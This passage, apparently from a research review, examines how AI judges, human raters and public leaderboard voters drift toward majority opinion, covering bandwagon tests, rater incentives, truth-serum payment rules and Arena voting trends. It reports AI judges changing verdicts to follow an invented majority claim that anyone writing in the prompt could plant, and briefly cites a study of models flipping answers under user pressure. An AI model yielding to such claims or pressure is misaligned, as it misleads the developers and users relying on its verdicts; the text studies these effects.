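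The factual results also need some caution. For both reasoning models, the reported history figures match the psychology figures exactly, which may be a copying error. Accuracy can also stay level while many answers change. In chemistry, GPT-4o kept only 37% of its answers but lost just 10 points of accuracy, presumably because it often moved from one wrong option to another. Wang and colleagues don't report how often answers changed when a question was simply repeated without the claim, so we don't know how many of these changes the claim caused.

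The two kinds of dataset probably differ because a majority claim influences a judge most when the judge has few other grounds for choosing. The pairs in Emerton, where the losses were largest, consist of answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, according to Lukassen and colleagues, so the two answers are often close in quality. An exam question, by contrast, has a correct answer that a capable model can work out.

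Wang and colleagues liken the judges' written reasoning to the way people respond to social pressure. It began with an independent assessment, then turned to the claimed consensus, and then revised the criteria until they favoured the popular answer. This text may not show what caused the verdict, but a developer who reads only the final explanation could still mistake a bandwagon effect for a judgement about quality.

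### Judges in October 2026

The October 2026 study covers fifteen judges. Five are current language models that write a short explanation and then a verdict. Two are judges from the CALM study that are still available. The other eight are typed decision models, a new kind of system that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The median language-model judge of 2026 costs 37 times as much per verdict as a decision model, so developers may well start to use decision models for large volumes of scoring.

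Lukassen and colleagues call a result a bias only if the whole 95% interval for the excess lies above 5 verdicts per 100.

| Judge | Excess per 100 (95% interval) | Net change toward the "popular" answer, points | Bias by the study's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision models, 2026** | | | |
| Clef | 27 (23 to 31) | +27 | Yes |
| Perplexity Decider | 26 (22 to 30) | +26 | Yes |
| Jev 1.13 | 20 (16 to 24) | +22 | Yes |
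| Kev 4B | 19 (16 to 22) | +18 | Yes |
| Clef Flash | 12 (9 to 15) | +12 | Yes |
| D1 | 7 (5 to 9) | +5 | No |
| Tev1 4B | 4 (3 to 6) | +4 | No |
| Solar Decide | 3 (0 to 6) | +6 | No |
| **Language models, 2026** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 (4 to 9) | +8 | No |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 (3 to 9) | +9 | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 (4 to 7) | +7 | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 (1 to 6) | +5 | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 (0 to 2) | +1 | No |
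| **Language models, 2024** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 (11 to 18) | +17 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3 (1 to 5) | 0 | No |

Five of the eight decision models and one of the two older language models passed the threshold for a bias, but none of the five current language models did. The result for the current models is weak because the intervals for four of them include the threshold of 5 per 100, so it doesn't establish that these four are below it. Only GPT-6.1 Sol is clearly below. With a threshold of 2 per 100, Sonnet, Qwen and Gemini would all have counted as biased. A net change of 7 to 9 points is also not small compared with the 6-point rise in win rate in the sugar-tax example.

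Newer language models aren't always less affected than older ones, and the choice of model seems to matter more than its year. A May 2024 version of GPT-4o moved as little as the 2026 models. Its excess was 13 in CALM and 3 here, but the later test used less randomness, more pairs and a shuffled order of answers, so the drop comes from the method rather than a change in the model.

Clef and Perplexity Decider are both built on Qwen3.8-27B, whose own excess is only 6, so something in the conversion from a language model to a decision model made the majority claim much more influential. Lukassen and colleagues can't tell whether the cause is the extra training, the format of the request, the lack of an explanation or the way the verdict is read out. Having to explain a verdict may help a model resist the claim. In one example from the study, Sonnet's explanation mentions the 90% claim and dismisses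 it because popularity isn't a measure of accuracy. But an explanation isn't enough on its own, since GPT-3.5 Turbo also had to explain its verdicts and still had an excess of 15.

Moving the claim into a separate field of the request, away from the answers, reduced the rise in Clef's probability for the favoured answer from 0.26 to 0.07. The move didn't help in general, since seven of the eight decision models exceeded the bias threshold in that format.

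A claim can also affect a score without changing the verdict. In the bandwagon test and three others, the median decision model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. If a developer uses that probability as a reward, training can turn a small shift in preference into a much larger shift in outputs.

### Is it wrong to follow the majority?

Following the majority was a mistake in these experiments, but only because the researchers had invented the majority and said it preferred the worse answer. The judging prompt told the models to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants, but it didn't tell them to ignore popularity. If 90% of people really had preferred answer B, that would be some evidence that B was more helpful, and a judge that couldn't tell which answer was better on the merits would have a reason to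 choose B.

The pattern of changes partly fits this reading. Across most of the tests in the October study, 30% of the verdicts that a decision model had given with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. The models mostly changed their verdicts on close calls, as a sensible person might. But a sensible person would also consider where the percentage came from, and the sentence gives no survey, sample or date. If a judge gives weight to an unsourced number, anyone who can write in its prompt can steer its verdicts.

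Close calls are also likely on contested public questions, where two competent answers argue for opposite sides and neither is plainly better. The bandwagon effect could therefore be larger on these questions than on code or role play, but none of these studies tested that separately.

### When AI judges read each other's verdicts

Some developers let several AI judges confer before they settle on a score, and the judges can then respond to one another's opinions. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of the false majority claim in a debate between two models. A judge gives a verdict, a critic instructed to offer a different view replies, and the judge may revise its verdict. Both see the claim. The researchers tried nine pairings of judge and critic on two datasets and measured how often the final verdict was the same with and without the claim.

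That share fell after the first exchange in all 18 cases, by 0.7 to 9.7 points and by about 4.4 on average. It did not consistently recover in later rounds. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but debate may simply add noise. A critic told to disagree probably makes verdicts more variable in general, and the study has no plain repeat of the debate to measure that variability. Consistency also fell in its tests of answer order, answer length and step-by-step reasoning, as one would expect if debate added noise.

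The same study tried a meta-judge, a model that reads the verdicts of several judges and then picks one or writes its own. Its consistency stayed close to a single judge's, usually within 2 points across all the biases. Results for the majority claim were mixed. On one of the two datasets, with four judges in the pool, GPT-4o-mini's consistency rose from 74.6% to 77.7% when it wrote its own verdict, while Llama 3.3's fell from 78.3% to 73.1%.

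Graders can also converge when nobody plants a false claim. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, used Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 to grade oral exams at New York University, first independently and then after each had read the other two models' scores and reasons. The models didn't know which model had written which assessment. In the autumn 2025 group of 36 students, the average scores out of 20 changed like this:

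| Grader | Before | Change after reading the others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 16.3 | −1.3 |
| Claude | 13.0 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.7 | +0.3 |

The three models gave identical marks on 29% of the individual criteria before this step and on 74% after it. For a second group of 37 students, the share rose from 49% to 86%.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that the graders responded to reasons rather than just averaging their marks, because the models cited passages from the exam when they changed a mark and the most lenient grader moved furthest. The second point doesn't support their argument, since the outlier would also move furthest under simple averaging. If every grader had moved 45% of the way toward the average of the other two, without considering any reasons, the changes would have been −1.3, +0.9 and +0.4.

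The citations are better evidence. In one case, a grader lowered a mark because another had pointed out that the student never worked through a project's second-order effects. But a model can find a quotation to support a mark it adopted for other reasons, and the researchers say they can't rule out anchoring, a pull toward numbers the grader has already seen. Their field report has no control group. Showing the graders each other's scores without the reasons, or showing them false scores, would help distinguish anchoring from a response to the reasons.

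Whatever caused the convergence, it narrowed the spread of the three graders' scores but barely changed their average, which was 14.3 before and after. A developer tracking only that average would have missed the 1.3-point fall in Gemini's scores on identical exams. Because each grader had read the others' assessments, their agreement was also no longer evidence from three independent graders.

### From a stated majority to real opinion

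A bandwagon effect can cause drift toward prevailing opinion only if the judge receives information about what people think, and that information is roughly accurate and changes as opinion changes. A frozen judge whose prompt doesn't mention public opinion can't respond to a change in it, even if the judge's excess is 27 per 100.

An AI judge receives information about what most people think when a developer gives it vote counts along with forum posts, or lets it search the web and read poll results. The answer being graded may also quote a poll. But in a frozen item the quoted poll never changes, so it can't reflect later changes in opinion.

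Even an AI judge that is told the poll results would probably drift less than the headline figures suggest. The experiments compare verdicts made without a claim about majority opinion to verdicts made with one, whereas in a real series of scores one percentage would replace another. The October study allows a rough estimate of the effect of changing the percentage. When the claimed majority rose from 60% to 90%, the median share of verdicts that stayed the same despite the claim fell from 93% to 89% for the current language models and from 87% to 80% for the decision models. If all the extra changes went toward the majority's answer, each percentage point added to the claimed majority would shift verdicts by about 0.13 points (4/30) for the language models and 0.23 points (7/30) for the decision models.

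Telling the decision models what most people think affected their verdicts more than raising the claimed percentage did. A claim of 60% changed about 13 verdicts in 100, and raising it to 90% added 7. If a scoring system began retrieving polls in March, its scores would probably jump that month and move less afterwards. The jump would reflect the new feature rather than a change in public opinion.

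None of the experiments tested a majority that changes sides, as in the sugar-tax example. The claimed majorities ranged from 60% to 90% and always favoured the same answer. A poll that moved from 45% to 55% might have a larger effect than these estimates imply, because the majority would switch from one answer to the other.

The wording also matters, because the sentence in the experiments is about which answer people prefer, while a poll is about which policy they support. A judge could follow the first and treat the second as background. To test this, researchers could take pairs of answers on issues with good polling and show each pair to a frozen judge without a poll, with a real poll from 2024, and with a real poll from 2026. Comparing the judge's scores under the two polls would show how much of a change in opinion passes through to the scores, and comparing its scores with and without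 a poll would show the effect of including one.

GPT-6.1 Sol nearly ignored claims about what most people think. Even if a judge ignores such claims completely, scores could still follow prevailing opinion once a successor trained on newer text replaces it.

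## Human raters who see the majority's answer or are paid to match it

People also change their answers when they learn what others chose, so a shift in majority opinion could change the labels given by raters who privately disagree with it. This can happen even when raters don't see anyone else's answer, because those who are paid for agreement can guess what others will say and match it.

### Switching to the larger side

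Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, showed 450 online workers a photograph of a jar of sweets and asked whether it held more or fewer than 350. Each worker answered alone, saw the answers of ten invented participants presented as real, and then had two chances to revise. The researchers randomly varied how many of the ten agreed with the worker, from one to nine.

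When most of the ten disagreed with them, 30% of the workers switched, compared with 7% when the ten were evenly split and 4% when most agreed. Over half the workers switched when nine in ten disagreed with them, but fewer than a quarter did in any other condition, so switching didn't rise in proportion to the size of the majority. This pattern comes from a single question with 50 people per condition, so its exact shape is uncertain.

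The main experiment used real groups of 20, who answered a factual question and then saw one another's votes. In the 33 groups that started with a correct majority, the share of correct answers rose by 9.3 percentage points on average. In the 26 that started with a wrong majority, it fell by 6.3 points. In one group, the majority for the wrong answer grew from 53% to 74%. People who started out wrong were more likely to revise their answers than people who started out right (21% versus 13%), but the difference was usually too small to overcome a wrong majority.

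If seeing the votes had the same effect on contested questions, pass-through could exceed 1. Suppose that it adds 8 points to whichever side is ahead, roughly the average size of the two changes above. If the raters' private support for an answer rises from 40% to 60%, the share of labels for it rises from 32% to 68%. Labels then change by 36 points for a 20-point change in opinion, a pass-through of 1.8, because the majority has changed sides. If private support rises from 60% to 80% instead, the labels go from 68% to 88% and the pass-through is 1. The calculation probably exaggerates the amplification for groups close to an even split, where Becker and colleagues expected less switching.

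Moral and political questions may well differ from these. The workers earned a bonus for accuracy, and other people's guesses about a jar are evidence about the jar, whereas their support for a tax is weaker evidence that the tax is fair. The experiment also can't distinguish workers who learned something from workers who didn't want to disagree with the majority.

The effect of seeing other people's answers also depends on the form of the answer. Becker and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments in which people exchanged numerical estimates instead of votes. One group estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. After its members saw one another's estimates, their average rose from 435 to 466, closer to the truth, but the share who wrongly put the meal below 600 grew from 74% to 84%.

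When raters move toward the group's average preference, a split vote can become unanimous even though the average stays the same. Say five raters prefer answer A to answer B by 3, 2, 1, −1 and −1 points, where a negative number means that the rater prefers B. The average is 0.8 and the vote is 3 to 2. If all five move 60% of the way toward the average, it stays at 0.8, but the vote becomes 5 to 0. A developer who keeps only the winner of each comparison, as most do, would record a unanimous preference for A.

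### One early vote

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a five-month field experiment on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. The researchers randomly gave some of the 101,281 comments a fake vote as soon as they appeared. According to Observatório da Imprensa, a Brazilian media-watch site, 4,049 comments received a fake up-vote and 1,942 a fake down-vote. The other 95,290 received no fake vote, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*.

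The next viewer was 32% more likely to up-vote a comment that had received the fake up-vote. This is a relative increase, so if 5 viewers in 100 would normally have up-voted the comment, between 6 and 7 would do so after the fake vote. The effect accumulated, and these comments ended with scores 25% higher than the untouched ones.

Fake down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted some further down-votes, but other users corrected them with up-votes, and the two responses cancelled out in the long run (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, suggested to MIT News that the asymmetry might come from users being generally generous on that site. If so, a scoring system with stricter users could show a different pattern.

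The higher scores might also have come from a change in who voted rather than in how people voted. Taylor reports little evidence that the fake votes drew in a different type of voter. However, the share of up-votes did change within subgroups of users, so he concludes that changed opinions account for at least a significant part of the effect.

The effect also varied by subject. Comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed herding after an up-vote, while those on economics, information technology and general news did not. Controversy doesn't explain the difference, since economics is controversial too, and the results don't support a simple rule that raters will herd most on chatbots' political answers.

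The experiment shows that displayed votes give early raters extra influence, though it doesn't measure drift. If the first raters of a new answer hold a newly popular view, its score could exaggerate the shift in opinion. If a frozen item from 2024 still displays its 2024 votes, they could pull raters in 2026 back toward the older view. Researchers who have a frozen item scored again should therefore hide its earlier scores.

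### When the suggestion comes from a model

Some annotation tools show people a language model's suggested label and ask them to review it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this on a subjective task in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). They recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations, not model outputs. The main set had 200 excerpts from New York discussions about health and vaccines, with 20 possible labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

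Without suggestions, the group's decisions included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed. When the tool showed GPT-4's suggestions, they included 81% to 87%, depending on the display format. The share rose even in the format that said the suggestions came from AI. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the tool highlighted the suggested labels in advance. A developer who judged reliability by agreement between people would have thought the data had improved a great deal.

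Some conclusions about the conversations would have changed too. Without suggestions, 4 excerpts got the label for people who based their vaccine decision on data, compared with 19 with suggestions.

The suggestions also inflated the models' measured accuracy. Schroeder and colleagues treated the group's labels as correct and calculated each model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds a label that the group rejected or misses one that it chose:

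| Model | F1 against people who saw no suggestions | F1 against people who saw that model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Both models' labels were the same in the two columns, so the whole gain came from the change in the human labels.

GPT-4 may have detected things that the unassisted readers missed, in which case some of the people who followed it were right to. The study can't settle this because the task has no agreed correct answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task that does have correct answers, asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports against suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. People caught 82% of the spelling mistakes and invented figures and about 77% of the figures taken from the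 wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the task's rules.

People do accept wrong suggestions, and more often when checking them takes some thought. In that experiment, people with a more favourable attitude to AI accepted more of them. But everyone saw a suggestion, so the results don't show how many of the harder errors people would have made without one.

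In both experiments, people followed the model's view, which may not be the view of most people anywhere. GPT-4 and Llama matched each other better (an F1 of 0.62) than either matched the unassisted readers, so switching from one model to the other wouldn't necessarily bring the labels back to what people choose by themselves. If newer training text changes the attitudes reflected in a model's suggestions, those attitudes could enter the human labels before the raters hold them, though neither study tested this.

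### Paid to agree

A rater might work alone, see no suggestions and prefer answer X, but be offered a 10-cent bonus for choosing the same answer as the majority of other raters. If this rater thinks there is a 60% chance that the majority will choose Y, they can expect to earn 4 cents on average by reporting X and 6 by reporting Y. A rater who cares only about the money will report Y.

Most people dislike giving a false answer, at least a little. Let $b$ be the bonus, $p$ the probability that the majority chooses Y, and $c$ the amount of money that would just make up for the discomfort of misreporting. A rater who prefers X reports Y if

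$$pb - c > (1-p)b, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad c < (2p-1)\,b$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $b = 10$ cents, misreporting pays an extra 2 cents, so raters will do it if avoiding the discomfort is worth less than that to them.

Paying raters to match the majority is enough to change the labels even if no rater's own preference changes. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer X and 45 prefer Y, and their discomfort with misreporting is spread evenly between 0 and 5 cents. In January, they all think there is a 60% chance that the majority will choose X. Misreporting is then worth 2 cents to the raters who prefer Y, which outweighs the discomfort for 40% of them (18 people). Those 18 report X, so the count is 73 for X and 27 for Y.

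In February, the news reports that Y leads a poll, and the raters now see a 60% chance of a majority for Y. The 45 who prefer Y report it honestly, and 22 of the 55 who prefer X also report Y. The count is 33 for X and 67 for Y, a 40-point rise for Y since January, although nobody has changed their mind. If the programme publishes the result and the raters' estimate rises to 75%, misreporting is worth 5 cents. All 100 raters would then report Y, although 55 still prefer X.

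The poll can shift raters' answers even if it is inaccurate or describes a population quite unlike them, as long as each rater expects the others to be influenced by it. This kind of drift is hard to interpret because the labels follow what raters believe about one another's answers, which may not match public opinion or their own.

Paying raters to match a fixed answer key would instead make the labels lag behind opinion. If a supervisor wrote the key in 2024, raters in 2026 would earn more by reproducing the views of 2024. An "accuracy" bonus on a subjective task rewards agreement if the programme defines the correct label as the one that most raters chose.

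The arithmetic assumes that raters notice small differences in expected pay, and they may not. Beck and colleagues paid participants £1.95 for the task and offered half of them a chance to win another £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference to their performance. But extra effort may not help much on a hard task, whereas anyone can write Y instead of X. The bonus in the jar experiment also rewarded accuracy, so neither study tests how people respond to pay for agreement.

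How much this matters for commercial preference data depends on how each programme pays raters and assigns work. Even if the contract mentions no bonus for agreement, a programme that stops sending work to raters who often disagree with the majority gives them much the same reason to conform, with far more than 10 cents at stake. Developers who buy labels would need to ask their suppliers about both pay and work assignment.

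### How to pay for an honest minority answer

Paying raters a flat fee removes their reason to misreport but gives them no reason to read carefully. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people behave as the designer wants, offers an alternative that rewards honest answers even when nobody can check them.

Peer prediction treats a rater's answer as a forecast of someone else's. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, attribute the method to a 2005 paper by Miller and colleagues. Suppose the programme knows that a rater who prefers X sees a 40% chance that a randomly chosen colleague also prefers it, while a rater who prefers Y puts that chance at only 20%. It then counts a report of X as a forecast of "40% X, 60% Y" and a report of Y as a forecast of "20% X, 80% Y". The rater earns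 a fixed sum plus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the colleague's actual answer. For a rater who prefers X, the expected logarithms are

$$\text{report X: } 0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.6\ln 0.6 \approx -0.67$$

$$\text{report Y: } 0.4\ln 0.2 + 0.6\ln 0.8 \approx -0.78$$

Honesty pays more, even though the rater expects the colleague to choose Y. But the programme needs the 40% and 20% figures in advance. If opinion shifts so that a rater who prefers X now expects only 25% of colleagues to agree, and the programme keeps its old figures, reporting X is worth −0.61 and reporting Y −0.57, so lying pays more. An outdated payment formula can therefore fail when opinion is moving.

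Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gets around this by asking the raters themselves. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains, each person answers the question and then predicts how everyone else's answers will divide. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted, however common it is. If $\bar x_k$ is the share of raters who gave answer $k$ and $\bar y_k$ is the average of their predictions for it (a geometric mean), then

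$$\text{information score} = \ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}$$

Suppose 45% of raters choose X, but the raters' predictions of that share averaged 30%. Everyone who chose X scores $\ln(0.45/0.30) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. The other 55% chose Y, whose predicted share averaged 70%, so they score $\ln(0.55/0.70) \approx -0.24$. Raters who chose X are therefore paid more, even though most raters chose Y.

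A second part of the payment is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. A rater who predicted 30% and 70% in this example would lose about 0.05, for a total of roughly 0.36 if they chose X or −0.29 if they chose Y. In a large group, a rater's own answer hardly affects this part, so they need to consider only the information score when choosing what to report.

It may look as though the method just favours minorities. It doesn't, because raters have to answer before they know which answer will beat the predictions, and their own preference is a clue. Suppose all raters start with the same belief: a 75% chance that 30% of the pool prefers X, and a 25% chance that 60% does. A rater who finds that they prefer X has some evidence for the second possibility, and Bayes' rule raises its probability from 25% to 40%. This is the rater from the bonus example, who prefers X and puts 60%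 on a majority for Y. If everybody else answers honestly, the information scores are:

| Share of the pool that prefers X | Probability, for a rater who prefers X | Score for reporting X | Score for reporting Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | −0.20 | +0.11 |
| 60% | 40% | +0.43 | −0.42 |
| Expected score | | +0.05 | −0.10 |

A rater who prefers X does better to report X under the truth serum, whereas the bonus for agreement favored reporting Y. For a rater who prefers Y, the same calculation gives +0.02 for reporting Y and −0.10 for reporting X, so both kinds of rater do better by answering honestly. Prelec's claim that the rule "removes all bias in favor of consensus" holds in this example.

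### When the truth serum stops working

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists the assumptions the guarantee needs. Raters must start with the same beliefs about how opinion is likely to divide, and those beliefs must treat the raters as interchangeable. Given the true split, raters' answers must be independent of one another. The group must also be large.

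The first assumption is less plausible for contested political questions. Supporters and opponents of a sugar tax, for example, may follow different news and start with quite different ideas of what the public thinks. Raters violate the independence assumption if they discuss items in a chat group or all see the same model's suggestion.

Small groups are also a problem. Schroeder and colleagues had only five people per excerpt, so each person's own answer made up 20 percentage points of the final share. According to Mytsyk and colleagues, later researchers developed versions of the method that work with small groups, one of which only handles questions with two possible answers.

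Raters could also collude. According to the 2016 framework, honest reporting produces a higher average information score than any other equilibrium (a pattern of answers from which no single rater would gain by departing). *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* cites work showing that some dishonest equilibria pay at least as much. A simple case favours the second claim. If all raters swapped X and Y in both their answers and their predictions, every ratio in the formula would stay the same and so would everyone's pay, but each label would be the opposite of what the rater thinks. Raters are unlikely to agree on such a swap. They are probably more likely not to understand the formula and to guess at what it rewards.

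The incentive to answer honestly also disappears when everyone knows how opinion divides. If a well-known poll led all raters to correctly predict a split of 45% to 55%, both answers would score $\ln 1 = 0$. Raters would in effect earn a flat fee for the answer itself, whether they answered honestly or conformed. This is likely to happen on heavily polled issues, which researchers would also choose for a study of drift toward prevailing opinion.

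Mytsyk and colleagues have tried the truth serum on language models. They had a model answer a true-or-false question many times while a user pushed their own view, treated each answer as a separate respondent's, and trained the model on the resulting scores. The share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Repeated samples from one model share the same weights and prompt, so they fit the method's assumptions better than a pool of people would. We can't tell from this result whether human raters would respond to payments based on the same scoring.

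Even if they did, the truth serum would remove only the drift caused by raters guessing what others will say. Raters who came to support the sugar tax between 2025 and 2026 would earn the most by reporting their new view, so their labels would still change.

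## Fifteen months of public votes on chatbots that did not change

To measure drift, researchers need people to score the same item at different dates, and few organisations arrange that. Arena, a public leaderboard, did so unintentionally by keeping some older models available alongside new ones, so visitors in 2024 judged models that others had judged in 2023. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used these votes to test whether people had become harder to please.

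### Four buttons and a threshold

A visitor to Arena types any prompt and reads answers from two models, whose names stay hidden until the visitor votes. There are four voting buttons: one for each answer, one for a tie, and one labelled "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they built the site around comparisons because it is hard to get many different people to apply one grading scale. The "both are bad" button still involves some grading, because a visitor who presses it judges both answers against a personal standard of what is acceptable.

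Chen and colleagues kept only votes on models whose version was fixed. These were dated snapshots that a company offers as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0613, and open models with a single published set of weights. They excluded 23 names under which a company could swap one model for another. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Every vote still concerned a new prompt and two newly written answers, so this is a looser test than having people score the same text twice.

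The study's model of a verdict is simple. A voter perceives the two answers as having qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$, and has a threshold $r$ that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter presses "both are bad" if

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

If two answers have quality 6 and 4, a voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first, while a voter with a threshold of 7 votes "both are bad". The share of "both are bad" votes on an unchanged pair of chatbots can rise because voters raise their thresholds, because they read more closely and notice more faults, or because the answers get worse, for instance if people start to ask harder questions. Chen and colleagues call a voter "pickier" in either of the first two cases, which their data can't separate.

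### Why a comparison should hold steadier

A higher threshold turns some wins into "both are bad" votes, but it may not change the ratio of wins between the two models. Suppose that, ignoring ties, model A wins 56 votes in 100, model B wins 28, and 16 are "both are bad". If voters become stricter and each model loses a quarter of its wins, the counts become 42, 21 and 37. The share of "both are bad" votes more than doubles, but A still has two thirds of the votes that pick a winner.

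The usual derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula treats perceived quality as a model's score plus random noise that follows a Gumbel distribution. Under that assumption, the quality of the winning answer is statistically independent of which model wrote it, so a higher threshold removes the same fraction of each model's wins and leaves the balance between them unchanged. Real votes may not fit this assumption, so whether comparisons hold steady has to be checked in the data. For example, if A won mostly on hard prompts, with answers that were only just acceptable, stricter voters would take more wins from A than from B.

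### The main result

Arena's mix of models changed constantly, so Chen and colleagues compared each pair only with itself. For vote $i$ on pair $p$ at time $t$, they estimated

$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta \cdot \text{Months}_t + \mathbf{x}_i'\gamma + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

The left side is 1 for a "both are bad" vote and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_p$, a fixed effect, gives each pair of models its own baseline, $\mathbf{x}_i$ holds optional facts about the prompt, and $\varepsilon_{ipt}$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient $\beta$ measures the change per month. If the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 30% to 34% for two weak models and from 8% to 12% for two strong ones, $\beta$ reflects the 4-point rise, even if the site's overall share falls because it shows the strong pair more often.

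The share averaged 17.1% and rose by an estimated 1.71 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.1. A simpler count used the fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The rate of 1.71 points a month overstates the rise over the full fifteen months. It would add up to about 26 points, but separate estimates for each month put August 2024 only 17.8 points above May 2023. The rate mainly describes short stretches of 2024, because 92% of the votes came that year and half of all votes concern pairs that Arena showed for about two months or less. Among pairs that people judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. "Between one and two points a month" is a safer summary than 1.71.

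Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models had become much better. Chen and colleagues estimate that a model drawn from the August 2024 votes would score 78% against one drawn from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. The share stayed nearly flat because answers improved while voters became harsher, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

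These effects later stopped cancelling out. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk by a member of Arena's staff, reports that the share for votes between the site's top 25 models fell from 17–20% before reasoning models to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, and then to about 9%. Because the top 25 keep changing, these figures can't show whether people kept getting stricter after August 2024. Standards may have levelled off, or they may have kept rising while the models improved faster.

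### Comparisons in the same votes

| Change per month, in percentage points (standard error) | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.71 (0.18) | +1.91 (0.23) |
| One answer wins | −1.62 (0.14) | −1.96 (0.16) |
| Tie | −0.09 (0.22) | +0.05 (0.29) |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 (0.13) | 0.00 (0.13) |

The additional "both are bad" votes came almost entirely from votes that would otherwise have picked a winner. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, and that share had no trend in 2024. The 95% interval for its change over those months extends up to 1.9 points in either direction, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

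The evidence that comparisons held steady comes from 2024, and the results for 2023 are less clear. The stronger model's share fell during the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. Few people voted in those months, and on a small set of early models, so the fall may be partly noise. Voters may also have become less inclined to prefer the stronger of two early models.

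Chen and colleagues give each model a single Bradley-Terry score and use it to decide which model in a pair is stronger. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) shows that such scores are only approximate. When two versions of the same model compete, the log-odds that the higher-scoring one wins are 1.37 times what the scores imply, and the excess is almost the same when every model gets a new score each week. This error matters little here, because the trend in the table depends only on which model in a pair has the higher score, and each pair has its own baseline.

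The leaderboard can change even when voters' preferences between any two models stay the same. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) questions the rankings, which Chen and colleagues describe as sensitive to which models Arena samples and how. Changes to the voting page can also affect the rankings. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a 2025 redesign let visitors ask follow-up questions to two new models after voting. Including votes from these continued conversations lowered the scores of all Google's Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

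### The same voters or different ones?

Individual voters chose "both are bad" more often over time, so a change in who was voting, such as sceptics following early enthusiasts, can't fully explain the trend. Chen and colleagues followed voters through an identifier in the log. Among the 24,508 identifiers that appear over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.90 points a month within the same identifier. When they compared an identifier's votes only with its own earlier votes on the very same pair, the rise was 2.30 points, though with just 11,642 votes the interval runs from about 1.0 to 3.6. Keeping the same raters would therefore not by itself have kept these scores constant.

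Newcomers became stricter as well. Among first recorded votes, the share rejecting both answers rose by 1.25 points for each month later that a voter arrived. A newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers from a given pair of chatbots than a newcomer in May 2023. These people had no recorded history on the site, so whatever made them stricter had probably happened elsewhere.

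Chen and colleagues explain both results with adaptation-level theory, the psychological theory that people judge a thing against a reference formed by all their experience of similar things. As chatbots improve, the reference rises and an unchanged chatbot seems worse. The theory predicts that this happens slowly, and consistent with this, a single encounter with a strong model did not make a voter's next verdict harsher. But the log does not record which other chatbots voters used. The average strength of Arena's models also rose almost linearly over time (a correlation of 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over the same months, such as press criticism of AI, would fit the data equally well.

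Experience on the site had a smaller association with strictness. Within the same calendar month, votes from people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad". This compares different people, and those who vote that often may have been stricter from the start. Controlling for the number of earlier votes reduces the within-voter rise from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month, so most of the rise is associated with the date rather than with experience.

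All of these results depend on a voter identifier derived from a network address. Hundreds of people may share a university's address, so votes attributed to one voter may come from a changing group. The log doesn't record how often this happens. Conversely, an experienced voter who changes networks looks like a newcomer. Even if no first vote in May 2023 and every first vote in August 2024 came from someone with ten or more earlier votes, this would account for only about 2.6 of the 11.6 points, judging by the figure for experience.

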